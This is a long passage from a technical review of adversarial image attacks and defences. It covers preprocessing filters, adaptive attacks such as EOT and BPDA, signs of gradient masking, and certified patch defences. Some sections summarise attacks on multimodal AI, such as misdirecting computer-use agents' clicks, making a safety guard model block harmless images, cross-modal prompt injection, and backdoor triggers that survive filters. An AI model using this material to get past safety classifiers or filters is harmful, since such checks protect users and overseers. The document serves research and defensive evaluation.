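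A model may also make errors because the filter itself has damaged the image. Aldahdooh and colleagues report such errors only for the colour filter, which they also tested as an attack. It caused errors on 5% to 10% of clean images for the hybrids, 12% for ResNet-50, 13% to 23% for the plain transformers and 33% for VGG16. Low tolerance of distorted images may therefore explain VGG16's poor results. It probably does not explain the gap between ViT-L and ResNet-50, which tolerated the colour filter about equally well but had error rates of 88.2% and 27.9% after JPEG.

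The frequency explanation is therefore plausible but unproven. A direct test would compare plain and hybrid transformers trained the same way, and also measure how each filter affects clean images.

Aldahdooh and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack, expectation over transformation, which optimises the perturbation for its average effect over several filters, in this case five, leaving out the colour filter. ResNet-50's error rate with JPEG rose from 27.9% to 85.4%, and ViT-B's with non-local means from 35.9% to 86.4%. The lowest error rate for any model and filter was 63.8%, for T2T-ViT-24 with the crop. Against the crop, the attack did slightly worse than plain PGD on nine of the ten models, probably because it had to compromise between five filters. An attacker who knew which filter the defender used could concentrate on that one.

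### Filters in front of multimodal models

Three studies from 2026 tested simple filters on multimodal models, with very different results.

*MissClick* (Ran and Zhao, 2026) attacked OS-Atlas and UGround, two models that help software agents operate a computer. Each model receives a screenshot and an instruction, and returns the coordinates of where to click. An untargeted attack succeeds if the click misses the correct button or field, and a targeted attack succeeds if it lands on an element the attacker chose. The attacks took 100 PGD steps with a budget of 16 levels. The paper then applied either JPEG compression at quality 75 or a mild Gaussian blur with a 3-by-3 window.

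| Model and filter | Accuracy on clean screenshots | Untargeted attack success | Targeted attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas, no filter | 84.2% | 75.1% | 44.9% |
| OS-Atlas, JPEG | 79.3% | 19.6% | 4.6% |
| OS-Atlas, blur | 80.8% | 20.9% | 3.1% |
| UGround, no filter | 88.3% | 72.9% | 62.7% |
| UGround, JPEG | 87.5% | 16.8% | 3.8% |
| UGround, blur | 87.7% | 13.1% | 2.3% |

Both filters prevented most of the misdirected clicks. On unattacked screenshots, they lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point for UGround but by three to five points for OS-Atlas. Some of the remaining untargeted successes on OS-Atlas were probably not due to the attack, because Ran and Zhao counted only tasks that the model had solved on the original screenshot, and JPEG compression alone made it fail on at least 5.9% of those.

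Filtering reduced the success of targeted attacks more, because a filter can stop them by moving the click anywhere outside the element the attacker chose. The click may still be wrong, so a low targeted success rate does not mean the agent did what the user wanted. Ran and Zhao state that their results apply only to attacks made without regard to the filter.

The filters were much less effective against Shi and colleagues' attack, which makes guard models block harmless images. Guard models check each request to a multimodal model and block those they classify as unsafe. With a budget of eight levels, the attack succeeded 78.4% of the time on Llama Guard 3 Vision, a guard model from Meta. JPEG at quality 75 reduced this to 71.2%, Gaussian blur to 67.0% and averaging to 61.4%. Shi and colleagues do not report how often the guard model blocked unattacked images after filtering.

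JPEG at the same quality thus removed about three-quarters of the untargeted attack success in Ran and Zhao's test and less than a tenth in Shi and colleagues', even though Ran and Zhao allowed twice the perturbation. Several differences could explain this gap, and the studies do not separate them. Shi and colleagues point to their attack's objective, which pushes the model's internal representation of the image towards those of many unsafe images at once and may produce a broader pattern than imitating a single image would. Their attack also ran for 2,000 steps instead of 100, which may have left the wrong answer further ahead. The tasks differ too, since a guard model only has to choose between "safe" and "unsafe" while a click has to land in a small area.

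A perturbation that survives a filter may still fail to transfer to other models. Shi and colleagues' perturbations mostly survived blurring, but their success rate on other guard models was at most 3.7%.

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models*, altered images so that the model answered the attacker's question instead of the user's. They computed the perturbations on MiniGPT-4 with a Llama 2 language model and tested them on that model and four others. The table gives attack success rates on MS-COCO photographs with a base budget of 16 levels.

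| Target model | No filter | Random resizing and padding | Small random rotation | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 with Llama 2 | 100% | 13.7% | 22.6% | 12.8% |
| MiniGPT-4 with Vicuna | 90.2% | 4.9% | 9.8% | 5.9% |
| InstructBLIP | 90.6% | 17.7% | 16.7% | 8.8% |
| BLIP-2 | 96.1% | 24.5% | 18.6% | 8.8% |
| BLIVA | 91.2% | 21.6% | 19.6% | 10.8% |

Resizing and rotation each stopped at least three-quarters of the attacks on these photographs, though Yang and colleagues describe the protection as limited. Both were less effective on ImageNet, where up to 38.8% of attacks still succeeded after random resizing.

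JPEG compression and random resizing worked even though the attackers had partly prepared for such filters. Yang and colleagues optimised each perturbation over copies of the image that were scaled, rotated, blurred or otherwise altered, and penalised fine detail to make the perturbation smoother. This preparation may have failed because the altered copies did not closely match the filters.

The success rates do not measure whether the model answered the user's question correctly, so a filter that turned the answer into nonsense would also count as having stopped the attack. Yang and colleagues' main results for these filters do not include accuracy on clean images, so any loss of accuracy on them is unknown.

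### When a filter helps

A simple linear model helps to explain why the results vary so much. Suppose the correct answer leads the nearest wrong answer by m points on the clean image, and the perturbation lowers this lead by p. The attack succeeds if p is larger than m. Now suppose the filter leaves a share r of the perturbation's effect and changes the lead on the clean image from m to m′. The model gives the correct answer again if

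m′ > r · p

If a clean image has a lead of 4 and the attacker stops as soon as the answer changes, at p = 4.1, a filter that doesn't damage the object needs to remove only about 3% of the perturbation's effect to restore the correct answer. If the attacker continues to p = 20, the filter has to remove more than 80%. If the filter damages the object and this lowers the lead to 2, it has to remove more than 90%.

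The filter is most useful when the model tolerates it, so that m′ stays close to m. A defender can check this by filtering clean images before any attack. UGround tolerated JPEG better than OS-Atlas did, and Guo and colleagues showed that training on filtered images can improve a network's tolerance.

The defender also benefits when an attack only just changes the model's answer. In Aldahdooh and colleagues' experiments, the two-pixel crop worked well against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for a minimal perturbation, but against PGD with a budget of four levels it left ResNet-50 with an error rate of 86.8%. The attacker controls this margin and can widen it by continuing to optimise after the answer has changed.

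Finally, a filter helps only if it removes the kind of perturbation the attacker used. Blurring, JPEG and downsampling usually remove fine detail, which attackers may avoid even when they know nothing about a particular defence. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) describes a transfer attack that optimises each perturbation over cropped, shifted and noisy copies of the image, including some shrunk to half or three-quarters size and then enlarged again. This is meant to make the perturbation work on other models, but it also makes the perturbation more likely to survive if a defender resizes the image.

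## Filters tested against attackers who know about them

An attacker who knows about a filter can treat it as part of the model. If the filter is g and the classifier is f, a white-box attacker can run PGD on f(g(x)) instead of on f alone. For blurring and averaging, standard machine-learning software computes the necessary gradients automatically.

Computing the gradient through the filter guides the attack towards patterns that survive it, so the attacker doesn't need to work them out. With block averaging, for example, all the pixels in a block have the same gradient, so PGD moves them in the same direction and the filter removes none of the perturbation. With a blur, the gradient is blurred too, which steers the attack towards broad, smooth patterns.

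### Filters that round and filters that vary at random

Some filters have no useful gradient. Reducing an image to three bits per colour value turns brightness into a staircase, and a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves it on the same step. Its gradient is then zero and PGD has nothing to follow. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, introduced a way around this called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real filter when computing the model's answer, but computes the gradient as if the filter had changed nothing:

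∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

The approximation is reasonable because a defensive filter has to leave the image looking much the same. It lets PGD keep moving a pixel in the harmful direction, from 120 to 122, 124 and 126, even though the filter's output doesn't change until the pixel reaches the next band at 128. About a quarter of eight-level shifts cross a boundary, and each of those becomes a change of 32 levels, so the average change is still eight levels per pixel, the same as without the filter.

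For a filter that changes the image more, the attacker can use a smooth imitation of the filter instead of ignoring it. Athalye and colleagues found that the attack often became much weaker or failed completely when the imitation replaced the filter in the forward calculation as well as the backward one. BPDA also tends to need more steps than ordinary PGD, because each step is slightly wrong.

Random filters cause a different problem. If the defender resizes each image to a random size, a gradient computed for one size may not apply to the next. The attacker can then use expectation over transformation (EOT), the method that Aldahdooh and colleagues used against five filters at once. It averages the gradient over several random versions of the filter at every step:

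∇ₓ E[L(f(t(x)))] ≈ (1/k) · Σ ∇ₓ L(f(tᵢ(x)))

Here t₁ to t_k are k random draws of the filter and E is the average over all possible draws. Suppose a pixel's gradient is +0.3 under seven of ten random crops and −0.2 under the other three. An attacker who uses a single crop moves the pixel the wrong way three times in ten. The average gradient over all ten crops is +0.15, and its sign gives the direction that does more harm overall. The attacker has to know how the defender chooses the crop, but not which crop comes up.

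### Signs of gradient masking

Rounding and randomness are two causes of gradient masking. Very long calculations are another, because gradients can shrink to nothing or grow out of control on the way back to the image. Athalye and colleagues list results that should make a reader suspect masking:

- An attack with one step succeeds more often than an attack with many.
- An attack without gradients succeeds more often than a white-box attack.
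- Random sampling finds adversarial images that a gradient attack misses.
- A larger perturbation budget does not raise the success rate.
- Some attacks still fail when the budget is unlimited.

In each case a stronger attacker does no better than a weaker one, or fails where success should be certain. The list can be applied to thermometer encoding, a defence that replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported a robust accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10 under a white-box attack that could change each brightness value by up to eight levels. Perturbations transferred from another model reduced accuracy to 67%. A white-box attacker could have used those same perturbations, so the 80% figure was too high. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to reduce accuracy to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieved without the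 encoding.

These signs can reveal a bad test, but a defence that shows none of them may still have masked gradients.

### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi had left adaptive attacks on feature squeezing for later work. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, carried them out the same year on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, testing the median filter, the reduction in brightness levels, and a detector that combines both. The detector runs the classifier on the original image and the two filtered versions, and rejects the image if the three sets of class probabilities differ too much. A simplified version of the detector had been right 98.8% of the time on MNIST and 87.5% on CIFAR-10 against attackers who ignored it.

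The adaptive attacks succeeded on every image, both against the detector and against each filter at its recommended setting, so the table compares the defences by how much the attacker had to change the image. It gives the average L2 distance, converted to a typical change per pixel value in brightness levels.

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 | 1.0 |
| Median filter | 11.7 | 0.9 |
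| Fewer brightness levels (two for MNIST, eight for CIFAR-10) | 35.2 | 4.3 |
| Detector combining both | 43.3 | 2.8 |

The median filter did not make attacks harder. On MNIST, a wider 5-by-5 median halved the change needed to fool the classifier, perhaps because it erases thin pen strokes. Reducing the number of brightness levels did help, and on CIFAR-10 it more than quadrupled the change needed.

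That fourfold increase is probably too high. An image that gets past the detector needs similar class probabilities before and after rounding, so it will usually fool the classifier after rounding too. Such images typically needed a change of only 2.8 levels, so the attack on rounding alone must have missed smaller perturbations. BPDA did not exist yet, and He and colleagues had optimised the image on the classifier without rounding, checking at each step whether the rounded version also fooled it.

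On CIFAR-10, the class probabilities of attacked images varied less between versions than those of clean images did (an average score of 0.168 against 0.225). A stricter threshold would therefore have made the detector reject many ordinary photographs before it caught the attacks it had missed.

### The ImageNet filters

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, whose designers argued that they withstood white-box attacks but offered no proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. Their new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. The two defences that held up used adversarial training.

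The six included the five ImageNet filters of Guo, Rana and colleagues, who had expected quilting and total variation minimisation to survive informed attackers. EOT alone defeated random cropping, and BPDA alone defeated JPEG and bit-depth reduction. Defeating quilting and total variation minimisation required both. The best filter had kept accuracy above 60%, but the new attacks reduced it to 0% and produced the attacker's chosen wrong class on every image. The defence might be stronger if the defender could keep the exact quilting process secret.

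Random resizing and padding failed in the same way. Xie and colleagues had tried an attack on a small, fixed set of sizes and positions, which left Inception-v3 with an accuracy of 32.8%. They dismissed an attack over many more combinations as computationally impossible. But EOT doesn't need to cover all 12,528 combinations, because averaging over a fresh sample at each step is good enough. With a budget of eight levels, EOT reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even when an attack counted as successful only if the model was wrong in all ten random trials.

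Designers of later defences usually ran adaptive attacks, but often weak ones. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen published defences whose designers had attempted adaptive tests. *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) describes a defence, accepted at a leading security conference, whose accuracy fell to 0% after Carlini corrected one line of the test code.

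### Perturbations without fine detail

An attacker who suspects a filter but doesn't know which one can guess that it removes fine detail, and use only coarse patterns.

Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, tested how much restricting perturbations to low frequencies hinders an attacker. They represented a perturbation as a sum of wave patterns and kept only the coarsest eighth in each direction, which left 2,352 adjustable values out of 150,528. A white-box attack on an undefended ResNet-50 still succeeded on every image, but the typical change per pixel value rose from 1.3 levels without the restriction to 2.1 with it. With only 147 adjustable values, the attack succeeded 56% of the time.

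They then attacked filtered models with the boundary attack, which does not use gradients. It starts from an image that the model already gets wrong and moves it step by step towards the original, keeping only the moves that leave the answer wrong. The standard version made no progress against JPEG at quality 75 or reduction to three bits. The version limited to coarse patterns got past both, with a typical change of about eight levels after 30,000 queries. It worked without knowledge of which filter was in use, so keeping the filter secret would not have stopped it.

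Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, applied the idea to the four best defences from the 2017 competition in which Xie and colleagues came second. Each defence put a filter in front of a group of classifiers that included the same adversarially trained network. The filters were a trained noise remover, random resizing and padding, a set of random shifts and rotations, and a median filter. Sharma and colleagues used only that network. They computed the perturbations on it without a filter, using a budget of 16 levels for untargeted attacks, and then tested them with each filter in front of it.

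The filters gave almost no protection against coarse perturbations. Attacks succeeded as often with the competition-winning noise remover as without it. Perturbations made only of fine, medium or randomly chosen patterns were less effective than coarse ones, so the advantage came from the coarseness and not just from having fewer values to search.

Coarse patterns gave the attacker no advantage against undefended ImageNet models. On CIFAR-10, restricting the attack to the four coarsest frequencies in each direction lowered its success rate against an adversarially trained network from 54.6% to 26.5%, probably because a 32-pixel image has few frequencies to choose from. Coarse patterns are also easier to see. Sharma and colleagues found them visible at 16 levels, although the objects remained recognisable, and suggested that a model relying on coarse structure might still resist perturbations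 that people cannot see. The white-box results of Guo, Frank and Weinberger count against this suggestion, since a typical change of 2.1 levels was enough to fool an undefended network.

### Ensemble everything everywhere

A more elaborate defence shows the network several shrunken copies of an image at once. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, justified this design by comparison with human vision. A person's eyes constantly make small movements, and the retina resolves less detail and colour away from its centre. The brain therefore recognises an object from a stream of shifted and blurred versions, while an ordinary classifier learns from single sharp frames. The paper proposed that this difference helps explain why small perturbations fool networks but not people.

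One defence shrinks copies of a 32-pixel CIFAR image to 16, 8 and 4 pixels, enlarges them to the original size and stacks them with a full-size copy, which gives 12 colour channels instead of three. Every copy also receives random noise with a strength of a tenth of the brightness range, a shift of up to three pixels, and small changes in contrast and colour. The network learns to classify all four copies together.

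The defence also uses the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that when an attack made a network label a dog as a car, classifiers attached to its earlier layers often still labelled it as a dog. They designed a voting rule, CrossMax, to combine these classifiers without letting one very confident classifier decide the result. CrossMax subtracts each classifier's highest score from all its scores, then subtracts each class's highest score across the classifiers, and then takes the median or another middle-ranking score for each class.

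Suppose three classifiers score "dog" and "car" as 5 and 2, 4 and 1, and 0 and 20, because an attacker has fooled only the last. The average scores are 3 for "dog" and 7.7 for "car", so ordinary averaging gives the wrong answer. After CrossMax's first subtraction the scores are 0 and −3, 0 and −3, and −20 and 0. The second subtraction changes nothing here, and the medians are 0 for "dog" and −3 for "car".

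Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that a fine-tuned ResNet-152, without adversarial training, reached robust accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack with a budget of eight levels. The CIFAR-100 figure was about five points above the best earlier defence. They also found that when they optimised images against their model, the changes looked like the target class rather than noise, and they took this as a sign that the model processed images more as people do.

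Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, attributed the result to gradient masking, and their first adaptive attack reduced robust accuracy almost to zero. The design gives good reasons to suspect masking. The random noise is about three times as large as the attacker's budget, so a gradient from a single noisy copy is unreliable. CrossMax also passes on only a middle-ranking score for each class, and the classifier that supplies that score can change from one attack step to the next.

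*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) documents an error in that first attack. The attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds. The code kept each pixel within eight levels of that round's starting image, but each new round started from the previous round's output instead of the original photograph, so the changes added up. Fort measured changes of about 16 levels after two rounds and 31 after four, and in principle 20 rounds could reach 160. One attacked image that he reproduces had changed by 83 levels and was obviously damaged. Zhang and Florian Tramèr, the senior author, acknowledged the mistake in December 2024.

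The error had exaggerated the attack's success, but the corrected attack, which stayed within eight levels of the original image, still cut robust accuracy from a claimed 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from a claimed 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 result is far below the 44% that Croce and Hein measured at the same budget for ordinary adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues.

Zhang and colleagues tested 100 images on a model they had trained from public code, which was weaker than the one that scored 72%. With so few images, the result is uncertain by six or seven points either way. Fort ran his own adaptive attack on a stronger version that uses all 54 layers of ResNet-152, and reports a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. The two CIFAR-100 estimates are therefore fairly close, and each is about half the original 48% or less.

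Fort also questions whether every successful attack is a failure of the model. At a lecture he showed two attacked images in which the model had classified a house as a road and the sea as a mountain. The audience, choosing from a short list of classes, mostly agreed with the model. Zoran and colleagues had seen something similar when an attack on their model produced a recognisable beaver's head. A perturbation that has to change the coarse copies of an image as well as the sharp one will contain larger shapes, which people can see. Two selected images cannot show how often this happens. A fair test would have people classify a random sample of successful attacks, alongside the originals, without a list that favours the model's answer.

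### Filters that reconstruct the image

A filter can also try to reconstruct the clean image rather than remove fine detail. PixelDefend, one of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues examined, used an image generator to look for the most probable image within a small distance of its input. Its designers reported a robust accuracy of 46% on CIFAR-10 and considered it too slow and too deep to attack directly. Athalye and colleagues reduced that accuracy to 9% with BPDA, which avoids calculating gradients through the generator. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier brought no improvement.

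A more basic objection to any filter that reconstructs images is that it removes perturbations that make an image look unnatural, but a classifier can also be wrong about natural-looking images. Defense-GAN replaces an image with the closest one that its generator can produce. On MNIST, Athalye and colleagues found images that the generator could produce and that looked like the original digit, but that the classifier got wrong. A perfect version of the filter would return these images unchanged. The real filter was imperfect and altered them, so the practical attack succeeded only 45% of the time.

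DiffPure, from 2022, uses a diffusion model, an image generator trained to turn noise into a picture in many small steps. The defence adds noise to the incoming image, which should mask the perturbation, and the diffusion model then removes the noise. Because the process is random and has many steps, an attacker needs both EOT and a gradient computed through all of those steps.

*DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) compared its own defence with DiffPure. With a budget of four levels on ImageNet, a ResNet with DiffPure was 67.0% accurate under AutoAttack when the attacker ignored the filter. When the attacker used EOT, accuracy was 40.9% under AutoAttack and 36.4% under PGD. For the transformer DeiT-S, the three figures were 63.2%, 43.2% and 37.6%. Diffusion kept much more accuracy than JPEG did. In the same study, adaptive attacks reduced the accuracy of all four models with JPEG to zero.

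The figures for DiffPure are still only upper limits, and probably loose ones. AutoAttack left more accuracy than plain PGD, which should not happen because AutoAttack includes versions of PGD. Guesmi and Shafique also could not run BPDA combined with EOT on DiffPure, because it needed more memory than their hardware had. An attacker might have enough memory, and Athalye and colleagues point out that a defence does not become more robust merely because attacking it takes longer.

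The defender must also purify every image, which took between 5.5 and 17 seconds each in this comparison. Purification lowered accuracy too. DeiT-S classified 73.6% of clean images correctly with DiffPure, compared with 82.4% with Guesmi and Shafique's filters.

### Filters with conflicting gradients

EOT works because different random versions of a filter usually have similar gradients, so their average points in a useful direction. Guesmi and Shafique built DRIFT, published in September 2025, to make these gradients differ. It puts a filter chosen at random from four small learned filters in front of an unchanged classifier. Each filter has two convolutional layers and adds a slight correction to the image.

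DRIFT's training aims for the classifier to give the right answer through every filter, including on images attacked without regard to the filters. It also aims to make the gradients through different filters point in unrelated directions. To do this, it penalises high values of the squared cosine of the angle between two gradients, which is 1 when they are parallel and 0 when they are perpendicular.

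The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack with a budget of four levels.

| Model | No attack | Attacker ignores the filters | EOT | BPDA and EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-v2 | 84.7% | 74.3% | 50.1% | 58.7% |
| Inception-v3 | 81.0% | 76.5% | 49.7% | 51.1% |
| DeiT-S | 82.4% | 76.2% | 48.0% | 55.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.5% | 77.3% | 54.9% | 61.2% |

The EOT column is a better estimate of robust accuracy than the last column, which Guesmi and Shafique emphasise. The filters are smooth and have exact gradients, so BPDA only replaces a correct gradient with an approximate one. Robust accuracy was therefore at most 48% to 55%. Even this would be remarkably high for a defence that leaves the classifier unchanged, and there are several reasons to doubt it.

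The conflicting gradients account for nearly all of the robustness. When Guesmi and Shafique trained the filters without the penalty on agreement, accuracy under adaptive PGD was between 3% and 10%, compared with between 48% and 57% with the penalty. Their theory bounds how well a perturbation made for one filter transfers to the others. An attacker who knows about DRIFT would not target just one filter, because there are only four and it is easy to compute the gradients through all of them.

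Perpendicular gradients should hinder such an attacker only moderately. If four gradients are perpendicular and equally long, a small step along their sum raises the loss for each filter half as fast as a step aimed at that filter alone. To a first approximation, an attacker with an L2 budget therefore needs twice the perturbation. In Shao and colleagues' tests, undefended ImageNet models failed almost completely at 0.77 levels, so a factor of two does not explain why half the images survive four levels. Either the filters also reduce the model's sensitivity in some other way, or the attacks stopped too early. The adaptive attacks used 40 steps, while Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 to ensure convergence.

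One result on ResNet-v2 resembles the signs of gradient masking. PGD with EOT took the filters into account, which should have given it a clear advantage, but it reduced accuracy to 53.8%, while an attack that ignored the filters but used a more stable estimate of the gradient reduced it to 53.4%.

Guesmi and Shafique checked for gradient masking by measuring the gradients and plotting the loss around an image. The gradients were neither tiny nor enormous, and the plot was smooth. But the plot extends only 3/255 of the brightness range from the image in L2 distance, whereas changing every value in a 224×224 colour image by four levels moves it about 500 times as far. The smooth plot therefore does not show that gradients lead the attacker to the best perturbation further out. A more informative test would attack all four filters at once with thousands of steps and many random starts, and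 compare the result with a gradient-free attack.

### Adaptive attacks on a filtered multimodal model

In tests by Ran and Zhao and by Yang and colleagues, filters in front of multimodal models stopped most attacks, but the attackers had not optimised through the filters. In *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (May 2026), Wang, Bai and colleagues tested attacks that allowed for the filter and attacks that did not. They studied a model that an attacker had tampered with before anyone used it, so that certain perturbed images made it produce a fixed phrase. The perturbation budget was 32 levels. The table gives the attack success rate in each case.

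| Filter | Strength | Attacker ignores the filter | Attacker allows for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | Quality 75 | 0% | 93.0% |
| JPEG | Quality 50 | 0% | 88.5% |
| JPEG | Quality 30 | 0% | 82.5% |
| Gaussian blur | Width 0.5 | 29.5% | 98.0% |
| Gaussian blur | Width 1.0 | 0% | 97.5% |
| Gaussian blur | Width 1.5 | 0% | 97.0% |
| Bit-depth reduction | 6 bits | 98.9% | 99.0% |
| Bit-depth reduction | 5 bits | 82.0% | 98.8% |
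| Bit-depth reduction | 4 bits | 0% | 99.0% |

In a non-adaptive test, JPEG, the two stronger blurs and four-bit reduction would appear to be perfect defences. Wang and colleagues built their adaptive attacks from existing techniques: exact gradients for the blur, a smooth approximation of JPEG, and, for bit-depth reduction, the version of BPDA that ignores the rounding.

Stronger JPEG compression reduced the informed attacker's success rate from 93.0% at quality 75 to 82.5% at quality 30. Either heavy compression removes some of the attacker's options, or the attacker's approximation of JPEG becomes less accurate as the rounding gets coarser. A longer attack or a better approximation could distinguish between these explanations.

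The success rates may be higher than they would be on an ordinary model, because the budget was four times the eight levels common on CIFAR-10 and the tampering had given the attacker an unusually easy target. Both attackers had the same budget and the same tampered model, so these advantages don't explain the difference between the two columns.

The filters also made the model's descriptions of clean images slightly worse. Without a filter, the captions scored 0.185 on a measure of whether they name the right objects, attributes and relations. The filters lowered that score by 0.003 to 0.014, and the strongest blur lowered it the most.

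## Proofs that a model's answer cannot be changed

Some defences offer certified robustness, which is shown by a proof rather than by tests against particular attacks. Their designers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which the proof holds.

Soft attention cannot provide such a proof by itself, because an attacker can change the attention weights by changing the image. But if a defence hides all of the image except a narrow band, and the band's position doesn't depend on the image, the pixels outside the band cannot affect the classifier's answer.

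### Voting over narrow bands

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, used this fact to defend against adversarial patches. Their method, derandomised smoothing, has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on images in which only one vertical band, say 19 pixels wide, is visible.
2. Take a new image, hide everything except the band that starts at the left edge, and classify what remains.
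3. Do the same for a band starting at every other column. Bands that run past the right edge continue at the left, so an image 224 pixels wide gives 224 votes.
4. Return the class with the most votes.

A patch m pixels wide overlaps at most m + s − 1 bands of width s. For a 32-pixel patch and 19-pixel bands, that is 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 bands. The patch cannot affect the other 174 votes. At worst, the attacker moves all 50 votes from the winning class to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by 100, so no such patch can overturn a lead of more than 100 votes. If "dog" has 150 votes and "cat" has 40, the attacker can only narrow this to 100 to 90. If "dog" has 140 and "cat" has 60, the attacker might reach 90 to 110, so the proof fails, although a patch that achieves this may not exist.

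An older form of smoothing kept randomly scattered pixels instead of a band, but this works poorly against patches. In Levine and Feizi's example of a 3-by-3 patch on an 8-by-8 image, four scattered pixels include at least one attacked pixel 46% of the time, compared with 25% for a 2-by-2 block. Scattered pixels also allow so many combinations that a defender can only sample them. With bands, the defender can count every vote, so the guarantee is certain rather than probable.

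The method greatly reduced accuracy. On ImageNet, with patches covering 2% of the image, certified accuracy was 13.9% and clean accuracy was 44.6%. On CIFAR-10, with 5-by-5 patches, certified accuracy was 57.6% and clean accuracy was 83.8%, compared with 30.3% and 47.8% for the best earlier certified defence.

### Transformers that drop hidden tokens

A convolutional network has to process the hidden part of the image as blank pixels. A transformer can leave out the tokens for hidden patches, because each remaining token carries a code for its position. With 16-pixel patches, a visible band 19 pixels wide usually crosses two of the 14 columns of patches, so the model processes 28 tokens instead of 196. Attention also connects the top of the band to the bottom in a single layer.

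Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, tested whether this helps. The table gives their results on ImageNet for 32-pixel patches, which cover 2% of the image.

| Classifier | Band width | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Seconds per 1,024 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 19 | 51.5% | 18.3% | 149.5 |
| ViT-S | 19 | 63.5% | 31.6% | 14.0 |
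| Wide ResNet-101-2 | 19 | 61.4% | 28.1% | 694.5 |
| ViT-B | 19 | 69.3% | 38.3% | 31.5 |
| ViT-B | 37 | 73.2% | 38.2% | 58.7 |
| ViT-B, every tenth band | 19 | 68.3% | 36.9% | 3.2 |

ViT-S was nearly 11 times as fast as ResNet-50, a network of similar size, and ViT-B was 22 times as fast as Wide ResNet-101-2. Using only every tenth band reduced ViT-B's time to about five times that of an undefended ResNet-50.

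The transformers were also better at recognising objects from fragments. Without a defence, ViT-S was 3.8 percentage points more accurate than ResNet-50. With the bands, its lead was 12 points in clean accuracy and 13 in certified accuracy. Different pretraining may explain part of this gap. The guarantee comes from hiding the pixels and would hold for any classifier, so attention only makes the votes more accurate.

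### PatchCleanser's two rounds of masks

A narrow band contains little of the object, whereas *PatchCleanser* hides a small area and keeps the rest of the image. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so the defence tries a fixed set of masks. Wherever a patch of the assumed size is, at least one mask must cover it completely. For a 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image, 36 masks are enough. Each is 64 pixels wide, and they form a 6-by-6 grid, with neighbouring masks starting 33 pixels apart.

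In the first round, the defence classifies the image under each of the 36 masks. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer. If they disagree, it takes each mask that produced a minority answer and adds every mask in the set to it, one at a time. If a minority answer stays the same whichever mask is added, the defence returns it. If no minority answer does, it returns the majority answer.

The certificate has one condition: on the clean image, the classifier must give the correct answer under every pair of masks. Counting each mask paired with itself, there are 36 × 37 / 2 = 666 pairs. Suppose the condition holds and an attacker then adds a patch. Some mask, M, hides the patch completely, which leaves three ways in which the defence might return a wrong answer:

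- **All the first-round answers agree on a wrong class.** This cannot happen, because the answer under M is correct.
- **A wrong minority answer survives the second round.** This cannot happen either, because M is one of the second masks and restores the correct answer.
- **The defence falls back on a wrong majority.** In that case the correct answer under M was in the minority. It survives every second mask, because the patch is already hidden, so the defence would have returned it.

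The proof holds for any classifier and any patch contents. With a ViT-B/16, clean accuracy on ImageNet was 83.9%, compared with 84.8% for the undefended model, and certified accuracy against patches covering 2% of the image was 62.1%. With a ResNet, certified accuracy was 53.0%, so the transformer was again more accurate when pixels were missing. Both classifiers had extra training on images with large squares removed.

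### Patches that break the assumptions

These guarantees depend on the assumed size, shape and number of patches. If the real patch is larger than the defender expected, it may not fit under any mask, and the proof no longer applies. Larger patches require larger masks, which hide more of the object. *PatchCleanser*'s certified accuracy was 46.1% for patches 64 pixels wide and 20.5% for patches 112 pixels wide, which cover a quarter of the image.

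Thin patches and multiple patches are also harder to cover. In a test on 500 images, certified accuracy was 68.2% against a square covering 1% of the image but 49.8% against any rectangle of that area or smaller. It was 63.2% against one 2% square and 45.8% against two 1% squares. With two patches, the defender must check the classifier under every combination of four masks.

The 666 checks also need the correct label, so the defender runs them on a test set. A certified accuracy of 62.1% is an estimate for similar images and doesn't guarantee the right answer on a particular new photograph. Running the defence took about 0.67 seconds per image. A version with fewer and larger masks took 0.08 seconds, but its certified accuracy was 44.3%.

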